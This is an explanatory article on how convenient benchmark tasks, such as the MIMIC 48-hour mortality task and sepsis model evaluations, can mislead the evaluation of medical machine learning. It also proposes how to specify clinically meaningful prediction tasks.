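# How convenient benchmark tasks mislead the evaluation of medical machine learning, and how to design better ones

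## What a benchmark task is and what its score is taken to prove

Medical machine learning uses programs that learn from the records of past patients to predict something about new ones, such as whether a patient in intensive care will die or whether someone leaving hospital will be readmitted within a month. Researchers mostly test these programs on benchmark tasks. A benchmark task consists of a fixed dataset, a precisely defined thing to predict, a split of the data into a part for training and a part for testing, and a score. Different research groups can compare their results because they all use the same data and the same score.

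A score can support two different claims. If a model scores well at predicting kidney injury, a hospital may take the score as evidence that this particular model is good enough to use on its patients. Other researchers may take it as evidence that the method used to build the model is better than an older one and worth adopting for other problems. Evidence for one claim can provide almost no support for the other, and the two are easy to confuse.

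### Where the data come from

Most of the data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on a patient. *Deep EHR* (Shickel, Tighe and colleagues, 2017), a survey of deep learning on such records, lists their contents as demographics, diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, radiological images and clinical notes. Hospitals use these systems largely for administration and billing, so much of the content is coded. The ICD-10 catalogue alone has about 68,000 diagnosis codes (I509 stands for heart failure). A researcher sees a patient as a long, irregular list of dated codes, some with a number attached, that nobody compiled with prediction in mind.

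Privacy rules keep most of these files inside the hospital. The best-known exception is MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) traces it back to a collection of bedside waveforms from just over 90 patients. Version 3.1 of MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 stays in intensive care between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Any researcher who completes training in human research and signs a data use agreement can use the data.

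De-identification limits the questions researchers can study. The MIMIC team shifts each patient's dates by a random offset, which preserves the interval between two events but hides the actual dates. It also removes any date of death more than a year after the patient's last discharge. Researchers can therefore use MIMIC-IV for a task about death within 90 days of discharge, but not for one about survival at two years, even if clinicians would prefer it.

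### One task, field by field

A phrase like "mortality prediction" is too vague to define a task. *ACES* (Xu, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that extracts patients from a database according to a written configuration, and its worked example is death in hospital. The trigger is a hospital admission. The inputs are everything in the record up to 24 hours after admission, and the patient must have at least five entries by then. The patient must also still be in hospital 48 hours after admission. The outcome window opens at that point and runs until discharge or death. The model therefore predicts at hour 24 whether a patient will die in hospital after hour 48, and the test excludes patients who die on the second day.

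The same fields fit a different kind of task. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) includes one on acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

| Field | Death in hospital (Xu and colleagues) | Acute kidney injury (Pollet and McDermott) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Hospital patients still there at 48 hours, with at least five entries in the first 24 | Patients in intensive care |
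| Prediction time | 24 hours after hospital admission | 24 hours after admission to intensive care |
| Inputs | The record up to the prediction time | The record up to the prediction time |
| Outcome | Death before discharge | Acute kidney injury |
| Horizon | From hour 48 until the stay ends, however long that takes | The next 48 hours |
| Score | Left to whoever uses the task | AUROC on patients kept out of training |

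Prediction time is the moment when the model must produce its output, using only what staff know by then. The prediction horizon is the period after that moment in which the outcome counts.

In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) write tasks as short formulas, since most tasks consist of an outcome, a time window and sometimes a condition. Thirty-day readmission is defined as an admission within thirty days of discharge, given that the patient did not die before discharge. The condition is easy to forget when describing the task in prose, but without it, patients who died in hospital would be counted as having successfully avoided readmission.

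Small changes in a field produce a different task under the same name. Pollet and McDermott count readmissions to hospital within 30 days, and 20.85 per cent of their MIMIC-IV test cases are positive. *ReMedi* (2026), which presents a system for clinical prediction, also has a readmission task on MIMIC-IV, but it uses a 15-day window and a sample of 5,000 readmissions and 5,000 non-readmissions, so half of its cases are positive. Both papers could truthfully report a result for "readmission on MIMIC-IV", but the results would not be comparable.

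### How the score works

A model can memorise the patients it trained on, so researchers test it on others. In three of its six evaluation settings, *Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of electrocardiograms, uses 70 per cent of the data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) classes such a test as internal validation, because the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. In either case, the score needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the score of a simpler or older method on the same task.

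The usual score is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the idea. Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUROC is the chance that the model gave the higher score to the patient who had it, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here $S^+$ is the score of the patient with the outcome and $S^-$ the score of the patient without it. For example, if two patients with the outcome score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. Five are in the right order, and the exception is the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

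AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but surgeons who followed the new numbers would advise even the women at highest risk against advanced surgery.

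To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the patients who scored 0.9 and 0.6, and both measures equal one half. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both true cases, still with one false alert, so sensitivity rises to 1 and positive predictive value to two thirds. Lowering it to 0.25 only adds another false alert.

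The AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall) over all thresholds. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common the outcome is. A simple approximation, average precision, takes the positive predictive value at the point where the system reaches each true case and averages these values. In the example, they are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83, the same as the AUROC only by coincidence. If ten identical patients replace each patient without the outcome, the AUROC is still 0.83, since 50 of 60 pairs are in order. But the system must now flag twelve patients to find the two true cases, so average precision drops to 0.58 only because the outcome is rarer. For the same reason, a positive predictive value from a half-and-half mix such as the one in *ReMedi* would not carry over to a ward where one patient in five returns.

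Researchers disagree about which of the two to trust. Berger and colleagues want the AUPRC reported beside the AUROC when outcomes are rare, because an AUROC can look high while most alerts are false. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUROC is not misleading, because it measures only how well a model separates patients with the outcome from those without it. They say the AUPRC has no clear interpretation and leaves out the patients the system correctly does not flag. They add that even a high AUROC does not show that a model is useful. The two groups are close on this last point, since Berger and colleagues also hold that the right measure depends on the intended use.

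### Why representation learning leans on stand-in tasks

The kidney-injury model above can learn directly from past patients with and without kidney injury. Much current research instead starts with representation learning, in which researchers train a system on unlabelled or loosely labelled data to turn a patient record or signal into a list of numbers that later tasks can reuse. The part of the system that does this is called the encoder. Shickel and colleagues describe an early example, Deep Patient, for which Miotto and colleagues trained a network on some 700,000 records from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York to compress each record into a short vector from which it could rebuild the original. An ordinary classifier predicted diseases better from these vectors than from the raw records. The approach is attractive because medical labels are scarce and one encoder might serve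 many purposes.

It is hard to know whether an encoder is any good. Bengio, Courville and Vincent explain why in *Representation Learning* (2012), a general review. Someone training a classifier knows to minimise the number of wrong answers, but someone training an encoder optimises a quantity far removed from the final purpose, which is usually a classifier that somebody else will build later. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) points out that judging a representation by whether it improves later tasks requires knowing those tasks in advance.

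A recent experiment on health records suggests that the training objective can't be relied on as the score. *Are Joint-Embedding Predictive Objectives Effective for Longitudinal EHRs?* (2026) reports on encoders trained to predict an internal representation of a hidden stretch of the record. Their prediction error fell steadily during training, and the researchers checked that the encoders had not achieved this by mapping every patient to the same point. The resulting representations were still less useful for clinical prediction. Making the hidden stretch smaller made the training problem easier but brought no consistent gain on the clinical tasks.

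So researchers infer quality from later tasks, and they choose those tasks themselves. The standard instrument, which that experiment also used, is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, feeds each patient's record through it to obtain a vector $z$, and trains only a simple classifier on top:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A linear classifier can do little more than weigh the numbers it receives, so a good result suggests that $z$ already contained the useful information in an easily usable form. The alternative, fine-tuning, also changes the encoder's parameters for each task.

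The choice between fine-tuning and a linear probe can change a model's score a lot. Pollet and McDermott tested one pretrained model, MOTOR, both ways. For predicting a low platelet count in MIMIC-IV, fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 0.91 and the linear probe 0.81. For predicting mechanical ventilation, both reached 0.84. On the platelet task, the probe alone would have made the representation look poor, even though it held, or at least could quickly acquire, what the task needed. A probe score depends on the representation, the classifier and the task, but researchers routinely credit it to the representation alone.

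In 2017, Shickel and colleagues noted that many of the studies in their survey judged representations by auxiliary classification tasks. Researchers implicitly assumed that a better prediction must come from a better representation. The tasks and metrics varied widely. Some groups predicted the onset of heart failure and reported the AUROC, while others predicted the next medical code and reported how many of the true codes appeared among the model's top guesses. Two groups both predicted unplanned readmission, but one reported accuracy and the other precision, recall and a combination of the two. Researchers who had no prediction task devised their own similarity measures or looked at plots of clusters. Most of the data were also private, so outsiders could check few of the many claims to the state of the art. Weng and Szolovits (2019), in *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records*,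 add that a representation becomes biased towards a task when researchers also use that task to train it.

### What makes a task ad hoc

An ad hoc task is one that researchers choose because the data and labels are convenient, rather than because someone needs the prediction. Predicting readmission, for example, can be a sensible task for a hospital with nurses ready to phone high-risk patients, but it is ad hoc for a group that chose it because its database contains admission dates.

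Papers that use MIMIC habitually test on the convenient set of tasks. *HypEHR* (2026), which is mainly about answering questions from records, adds "four common clinical predictive tasks": mortality, readmission, length of stay and phenotype (which conditions the patient has). *ReMedi* uses the first three, describes them as standard and takes them from earlier papers. Harutyunyan and colleagues had already defined four tasks on an older MIMIC release in 2019. Later benchmarks are broader. EHRSHOT has 15 tasks on 6,739 Stanford patients, from intensive-care transfer to new diagnoses of lupus. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) uses EHRSHOT but, for convenience, cuts some of the tasks down to a subsample, because a few of its methods need a call to a language model for every patient.

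Researchers have decent reasons for working this way. Privacy restrictions leave those without a hospital's data only a handful of public databases. Berger and colleagues describe this problem for electrocardiograms, which hospitals record in huge numbers but rarely share, so the field keeps reusing the same few public sets. Labels also cost money because a cardiologist has to read each tracing, whereas deaths and discharges are already dated in the record. A shared task, even an artificial one, also lets others rerun the experiment, which the private studies of 2017 did not allow.

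Despite these advantages, convenient tasks can mislead in three ways. They can inflate the score, for instance when the inputs contain traces of the answer. They can hide whether the model would help anyone, because a model can predict death in intensive care with an excellent AUROC without changing any doctor's decisions. They can also make a new method seem superior when the data do not support that claim, for instance when it beats a weak baseline by a small margin.

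It is still unclear how badly convenient tasks distort comparisons between methods, but some of the evidence is reassuring. Pollet and McDermott ranked twelve algorithms on tasks written by experts and on tasks generated at random from event codes and time windows, and the rankings largely agreed. They still consider clinically meaningful tasks essential for deciding whether to deploy a particular model.

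## Stating the claim and the clinical decision before choosing the task

Randomly generated tasks may be good enough to rank algorithms but give a hospital little reason to deploy a model, because claims about a method and claims about a model need different evidence. Researchers also make a third, more ambitious claim, that patients do better when staff use the model.

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

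A group that claims its new method is better than an older one has to build models with both methods, using the same patients, the same inputs and equal care in tuning. It has to repeat the comparison on enough patients and tasks to make luck an unlikely explanation. The outcome being predicted need not matter much to a clinician, but the task has to be hard enough, and the test set large enough, to distinguish the better method from the worse one.

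A claim that a model predicts well in a given setting is about one finished model and one group of patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse, using 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. A machine-learning model called eCART reached an AUROC of 0.895. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can work out by hand, reached 0.829 and beat the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the AI scores, at 0.808. A hospital in that system can use this result, though a comparison by outsiders would carry more weight, because the authors' affiliations include a company, AgileMD. The study is poor evidence about methods because different developers built the models from different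 data, so eCART's lead may owe little to its learning algorithm.

Showing that a model improves care requires comparing patients whose clinicians had the model with patients whose clinicians did not. CONCERN, a warning system developed largely at Columbia University, estimates risk from how often and when nurses check on a patient. It gives the care team a new score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Its developers ran a trial that randomised groups of patients, and the American Medical Informatics Association reports a 35.6 per cent lower risk of death and hospital stays shorter by more than half a day. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, which met its primary outcome. A model estimated each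 patient's risk of death from their electrocardiogram and warned physicians when the risk was high.

The electrocardiogram trial shows that predicting death can be worthwhile when the prediction reaches someone who can act on it. But a trial tests the alert together with the staff's response to it, so neither trial shows that its model is better than a rival. A cruder alert might have worked as well.

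### The four tasks of the MIMIC-III benchmark

Most papers on hospital records make the claim about methods, and many of them test it on tasks that Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, defined on MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. (The journal version appeared in 2019.) They started from 42,276 adult stays in intensive care and used 17 physiological variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure. They defined four tasks:

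- **Death in hospital.** From the first 48 hours in intensive care, predict whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. Of 21,139 eligible stays, 13.23 per cent ended in death. The usual score is the AUROC.
- **Decompensation**, meaning rapid physical decline. Every hour, starting four hours after admission, predict whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. The answer is yes for 2.06 per cent of about 3.4 million hourly predictions.
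- **Length of stay.** Every hour, predict how much longer the patient will stay, in ten ranges from under a day to over two weeks. The score is a version of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises a distant miss more than a near one.
- **Phenotyping.** From the whole stay, work out which of 25 conditions the patient had, with billing codes as the correct answers. Twelve of the conditions are acute, eight are chronic and five are mixed. The score is the macro-AUROC, the plain average of the 25 AUROCs.

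Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a shared benchmark because nobody could measure progress while every group used its own data and definitions. They modelled it on ImageNet, an image-recognition contest whose winning error rate fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016. A public benchmark would also let newcomers start work without negotiating for hospital data or recruiting medical collaborators. They chose tasks that matched opportunities an earlier article had listed for large clinical datasets, and that together covered several kinds of machine-learning problem, including yes-or-no classification, assigning many labels at once and predicting a quantity. Covering several kinds of problem is sensible for a test of methods, but it has nothing to do with patients.

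The 48-hour window has a similar origin. Most earlier models for predicting death in hospital used data from the first 12 to 24 hours. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended this to 48 hours, as a 2012 competition had done, so that algorithms could detect changes in a patient's condition. They did not base the choice on a decision that doctors have to make at hour 48.

The decompensation task looks more practical because it borrows its outcome from a real programme, but it omits the programme's clinical response. On ordinary wards, abnormal vital signs trigger an alert, and a team of specialists comes to take over the patient's care. Researchers often judge such alerts by whether they predict death within 24 hours, and the benchmark adopts that outcome. Its patients, however, are already in intensive care, where a ward alert might have sent them.

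Researchers still use the 48-hour task. In *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (August 2026) used it on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to test a method that copes with missing notes or measurements. They excluded stays shorter than 48 hours and had about one death for every seven discharges. They call the task "48-hour in-hospital mortality", which a reader could easily take to mean death within 48 hours, but the 48 hours are the input. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (October 2026) also studies only patients still in intensive care at 48 hours, and lists this as a limitation.

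### Taking the 48-hour task apart

Yang and colleagues motivate the task by the need for timely risk assessment, resource allocation and clinical intervention. These are the usual reasons, but each should come with a specific user of the prediction. A doctor who learns at hour 48 that a patient is likely to die could treat more aggressively, but the patient has already had two days of intensive care, and the score does not indicate what else to try. A manager allocating beds would rather know which patients are about to leave. The most realistic bedside use is probably to help a doctor start a conversation with the family about how far treatment should go, but a wrong estimate could do great harm there.

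Hospitals already use predictions of death in intensive care to assess units rather than individual patients. They divide the number of deaths in a unit by the number a severity score predicted, and rank units by this standardised mortality ratio. The scores need only the first day's data, but their probabilities must be accurate, since the ratio is meaningless if the predicted number of deaths is wrong. Yang and colleagues evaluate models with AUROC, AUPRC and F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity), none of which measures whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.

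The requirement of a 48-hour stay is the main reason Harutyunyan and colleagues had only 21,139 of their 42,276 stays left for this task. Short stays are common in other data too. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* (Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues, 2026) found a median stay of about 43 hours among patients receiving full treatment in American units. *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission* reports that more than a third of patients had left or died within one day.

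Some of the excluded patients were never in danger and went home or to a ward, but others died quickly. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) covers intensive care in 2019 and 2020 at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital where MIMIC's data were collected. A quarter of the patients who died had spent 1.4 days or less in intensive care. The 48-hour rule would exclude all of them, including those for whom an early warning would have been most urgent.

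Death in intensive care also often follows a decision to limit treatment. Of the 1,259 patients who died in Siddiqui and colleagues' study, about 70 per cent had an order for comfort measures only, meaning that staff had stopped trying to prolong life. Only about 8 per cent were still due to receive every available treatment, including resuscitation. *End-of-life decision disparities according to the gross national income* (Martin-Loeches, Sprung and colleagues, 2025) shows that such decisions are common beyond Boston. It analysed 10,547 deaths in 199 units across 36 countries, and doctors had withheld treatment in 38 per cent and withdrawn it in 39 per cent. They had done one or the other in 80 per cent of deaths in high-income countries, while in lower-middle-income countries 71 per cent of patients died after failed resuscitation.

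These decisions usually follow from the illness, so the label is far from arbitrary. In the international data, the reason doctors gave most often was that the patient no longer responded to maximal treatment. Nyambod and colleagues also found that adding treatment limits to a standard severity score raised its AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.876. If the aim is to rank one hospital's patients by risk, ignoring the decisions makes the ranking only slightly worse.

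Decisions to limit treatment matter more when someone uses the predicted probabilities or applies the model at another hospital. In the same study, patients on full treatment died at 0.62 times the rate the score predicted, and patients on comfort measures at 1.87 times. Units limited treatment within the first day for anywhere from none to 27.5 per cent of their admissions. Balancing the units' patients for age, severity and ten other characteristics removed only about a quarter of the gap between the units that limited treatment most and least often. A model trained on one hospital's deaths therefore learns something about that hospital's practices. If doctors then used it to help decide whether to continue treatment, earlier decisions to stop would count as evidence for stopping again.

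*Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (Bellamy, Beam and Celi, 2020) also raises a concern about fairness. A homeless patient with no visitors and a grandparent with an attentive family may have different chances of dying with the same disease, and a model can predict that difference accurately without learning any medicine.

### One name, many tasks

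*Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (Purushotham, Meng and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rival benchmark on the same database, with different choices about how to predict death. Its tasks were to predict death in hospital, death within two or three days of entering intensive care, and death within 30 days or a year of discharge. The inputs were 17 cleaned-up variables, 20 raw ones or 135 raw ones, taken from the first 24 or 48 hours. About 1.4 per cent of patients died within two days, and 24.8 per cent within a year by the benchmark's long-term definition. Both tasks are called mortality prediction, much as the two readmission tasks on MIMIC-IV share a name.

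Bellamy and colleagues counted eight definitions of mortality and six feature sets in that benchmark. About 80 papers had cited it by 2020, but so few used the same combination that the results could not be pooled. The tasks of Harutyunyan and colleagues fared better because they came with one public split of the data and one definition each. Even so, only 19 of roughly 190 citing papers used exactly the same set-up. Some of the rest cited the benchmark only as background, while others changed how the data were cleaned or split, how the outcome was defined or which patients were excluded.

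Written descriptions are often too vague to rebuild a task from. *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit* (2018) summarises an attempt to re-create 28 studies of mortality on MIMIC. In more than half of them, the number of patients differed from the published figure by more than 25 per cent, because it was unclear which patients had been included. Shareable definition files, such as those of *ACES*, remedy this because another group can run the file instead of interpreting a paragraph.

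Standard tasks, even imperfect ones, are useful because they let readers compare models developed separately. Bellamy and colleagues screened 1,127 publications for a benchmark on tabular medical data that would allow this, and found only one benchmark with enough results. On it, performance had hardly improved in three years. Nobody could have discovered this from a collection of private tasks that each defined death differently. If every group designed a clinically perfect task for its own hospital, readers could not tell a better method from an easier task.

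A standard task still has to be useful for comparing methods, and the most popular one is weak even at that. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that predicting death in hospital was the only one of their four tasks on which most differences between models were not statistically significant, which they attributed to its small test set of 3,236 stays. Later researchers still attempted it more often than any of the other three.

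Bellamy and colleagues also discuss an argument by Futoma and colleagues that models for health care should not be expected to work everywhere. If that is right, they suggest, a benchmark may be able to drive progress in methods or in implementation, but not both. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since a well-specified clinical task can also rank methods. But it is a sound warning against using one score for both purposes.

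### What clinicians wanted automated

Research on medical text, like the work discussed so far on predicting outcomes from measurements, has a gap between the tasks that exist and the work that needs doing. *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs* (Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 450 clinical and biomedical text datasets from the literature up to late 2020. Of these, 205 qualified as benchmarks, meaning that other researchers could obtain them and that they came with a clear method of evaluation. Two medically trained reviewers judged that 135 of the benchmarks had some bearing on patient care. Of those, 117 tested a technical component, such as extracting terms from a document, and only 18 represented something a clinician does.

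The team compared the benchmarks with an earlier study in which health-care workers had rated how much they would like to see each of their activities automated. The fifteen most wanted activities that language technology could plausibly help with included these:

| Activity, most wanted first | Benchmarks that represent it directly | Benchmarks that bear on it indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports or evaluations | 3 | 0 |
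| Entering patient or treatment data | 0 | 0 |
| Developing treatment plans | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduling procedures or appointments | 0 | 0 |
| Processing billing information | 0 | 3 |
| Reviewing professional literature | 4 | 9 |
| Gathering information from patient histories | 1 | 9 |
| Processing X-rays and other images | 9 | 24 |

Eleven of the fifteen activities had no directly relevant benchmark, and ten of those had no indirectly relevant one either. Processing images, the activity best covered by benchmarks, was rated lowest of the fifteen. Blagec and colleagues suggest that privacy keeps administrative records out of public datasets and that researchers prefer problems closer to treatment. They also found benchmark questions that no clinician would ask, such as "What is not pictured in this image?"

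The count covers only public resources and predates the large language models that now do much of this kind of work. The tasks clinicians want to hand over, such as paperwork, also may not be the ones where help would benefit patients most. But the comparison is easy to repeat on a small scale, and a research group could ask ten clinicians what they would hand over before choosing a dataset. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at Berkeley, recommends something similar in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* She would interview practitioners about how the work is really done and collect examples from pilot use. She wants shared benchmark tasks to come from this kind of observation, rather than a private benchmark for every user.

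### Two specifications side by side

The table below adds the people and the existing practice to the fields that define a task. It compares the 48-hour task with an alert that Edelson and colleagues evaluated for detecting deterioration on an ordinary ward.

| Field | Death in hospital, 48-hour task | Ward deterioration alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who stayed at least 48 hours in intensive care, with a single such stay in that admission | Adults on medical and surgical wards |
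| Moment | Once, at hour 48 | Whenever the record produces a new score |
| Outcome | Death before leaving hospital | Death on the ward or direct transfer to intensive care |
| Horizon | None fixed; until discharge | The next 24 hours |
| Who acts | Not stated | Rapid-response nurses, who received alerts on their phones at four of the seven hospitals |
| What they can do | Not stated | Examine the patient, check vital signs more often, arrange an earlier transfer |
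| Current practice | Clinical judgement; severity scores from the first day, mainly for comparing units | NEWS or a similar points score |

Both tasks have the first four rows, which are enough to train and score a model. The other three determine whether the score can support a claim about care. The ward alert can be compared with existing practice, so its result can be expressed as work for staff. At the medium-risk threshold, eCART would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed 66 more deteriorations, and a hospital can judge whether that trade-off is acceptable. The comparison also matters outside Yale because NHS England uses an updated version, NEWS2, on its adult patients, and it produces many false alarms, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

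The ward alert has flaws too. Most of its 16,693 deteriorations were transfers to intensive care. Staff decide on these transfers, and their decision may depend on whether a bed is free. Edelson and colleagues did not specifically exclude patients receiving palliative care, some of whom nobody would have wanted to transfer. Filling in the table doesn't remove such problems, but it lets clinicians see them and object.

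Filling in the blank rows of the 48-hour task would change the other rows as well. Suppose the decision is whether to call in the palliative care team, which saw 28 per cent of the patients who died in Siddiqui and colleagues' study. The intensive care doctor would make that decision, probably at the morning round, so the model should make a prediction every morning, starting with the first, and include patients who arrived overnight. Death before discharge is then a poor outcome to predict, because a family will also want to know about the months afterwards. Death within six months would suit the decision better, and the dates of death in MIMIC-IV extend far enough to provide it. The model would be compared with the doctor's own estimate of the patient's chances. Hospital records seldom contain that estimate as a number, so the researchers would have to ask doctors for it.

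## Fixing the moment at which the prediction is made

In the palliative care example, the model makes a prediction every morning because the doctor could act on it then. Researchers who test models on stored records have data from the whole stay, so they can pick any moment for the prediction, even after looking at how the stay ended. This choice can make the same model look excellent or useless.

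Much of the evidence comes from studies of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before staff notice it.

### One model, three scores

Suppose a model scores two patients four times each. Patient A develops sepsis and gets 2, 3, 9 and 30. A doctor orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, after A's second score, and A meets the formal criteria for sepsis after the third. Patient B never develops sepsis and gets 1, 2, 5 and 4. Researchers often represent each patient by the highest score, since one high score is enough to trigger an alert. Over the whole stay, A's highest score is 30 and B's is 5. Counting only A's scores from before the criteria were met, A still ranks above B, with 9 against 5. Counting only those from before the culture, A's highest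 score is 3, so A ranks below B and the AUROC falls, although the model is the same.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this comparison on the Epic Sepsis Model, a form of logistic regression that scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic's record software covers 54 per cent of patients in the United States, according to its chief executive, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Michigan's university hospital alerts staff at a score of 6 or more. The team collected scores from 77,582 hospitalisations there between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9 per cent.

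They first took each patient's highest score up to discharge, then the highest score up to the time the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Finally, they counted only scores that also came before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. These signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
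|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The top row includes scores the model produced after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. In the bottom row, one flagged patient in twenty had sepsis, about the same rate a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

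The lower two rows differ because doctors usually act before a patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. They ordered tests or treatment first in 84.8 per cent of the sepsis cases. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues used the blood culture order alone as the cut-off, and barely changed, to 0.61, when they used fluids. Doctors may order a culture because they strongly suspect sepsis. The model also takes antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent predictive ability may come from the doctor's decision to prescribe them.

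### How much of the fall comes from the cut itself

An early cut-off also gives the model less data. Sepsis patients had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but 22 when treatment began. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate this effect from the model's reliance on doctors by dividing the sepsis patients into five groups according to how many orders they had at the start of treatment. In every group, the model did worse with data from before treatment than with data from before patients met the criteria, though the gap was smaller in groups with more orders.

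They then built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. It scored 0.60 before patients met the criteria and 0.51 before treatment, while the Epic model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Orders can't explain the baseline's drop of 0.09, so perhaps more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 would have happened to any model. The rest is consistent with the suspicion that the Epic model relied on clinicians' behaviour. This division is rough because nurses take vital signs more often when they are worried about a patient, so the baseline may also partly reflect clinicians' behaviour.

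The cut-off also changes the comparison with patients who never had sepsis. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay without sepsis was 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, five hours gives about 15 chances of a high score, and 86 hours gives about 258. In the toy example, patient B ranked higher in the last comparison only because all four of B's scores counted. If B's record also stops after two scores, the comparison is 3 against 2, and the pair is in the right order again.

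The main text of Kamran and colleagues' paper does not describe cutting short the records of patients without sepsis, as was done for patients with sepsis, and the percentages suggest that these records were left whole. The reported sensitivity and positive predictive value imply that the model falsely flagged roughly 14,000 to 16,500 patients at each of the three cut-offs, a spread that rounding could explain. Many patients without sepsis also have blood tests or antibiotics, so stopping their records at the first such order should have removed many of these false alarms. On these figures, the model flagged about one in five sepsis patients in the short time before treatment, and about one in five of the others over their entire stay.

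*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) shows that such an imbalance can lower an AUROC. The researchers tested a different sepsis model on intensive care patients from Boston and Berlin. They paired each patient without sepsis with a sepsis patient and ended both records at the same number of hours after admission. This raised the AUROC computed from each patient's highest score by 0.04 in the Boston data and 0.08 in the Berlin data. A correction of that size would lift Kamran and colleagues' 0.47 to about 0.55 at most, though the imbalance in Michigan may have been larger. The opposite imbalance probably raised the 0.87, because the sepsis patients stayed a median of 268 hours in total and had more chances of a high score.

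So the 0.47 is weak evidence that the model ranks patients no better than chance at any given moment. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that cutting records short generally changes the patients and the frequency of the outcome, so the drop does not directly measure what clinicians contributed. The sensitivity is more robust because it depends only on the sepsis patients. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 20 per cent of them before anyone had acted. Staff would also have to answer the false alarms raised over a whole stay. A hospital would have good reason to distrust this model as an early warning.

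In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, and that it had cut the odds of dying from sepsis by 44 per cent and brought antibiotics forward by about 40 minutes without increasing their use. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Even if Epic's figures are right, they do not contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered a culture could still prompt a busy team to act sooner. But it would then be working as a reminder, and a simple rule that flagged culture orders without an antibiotic might be just as effective.

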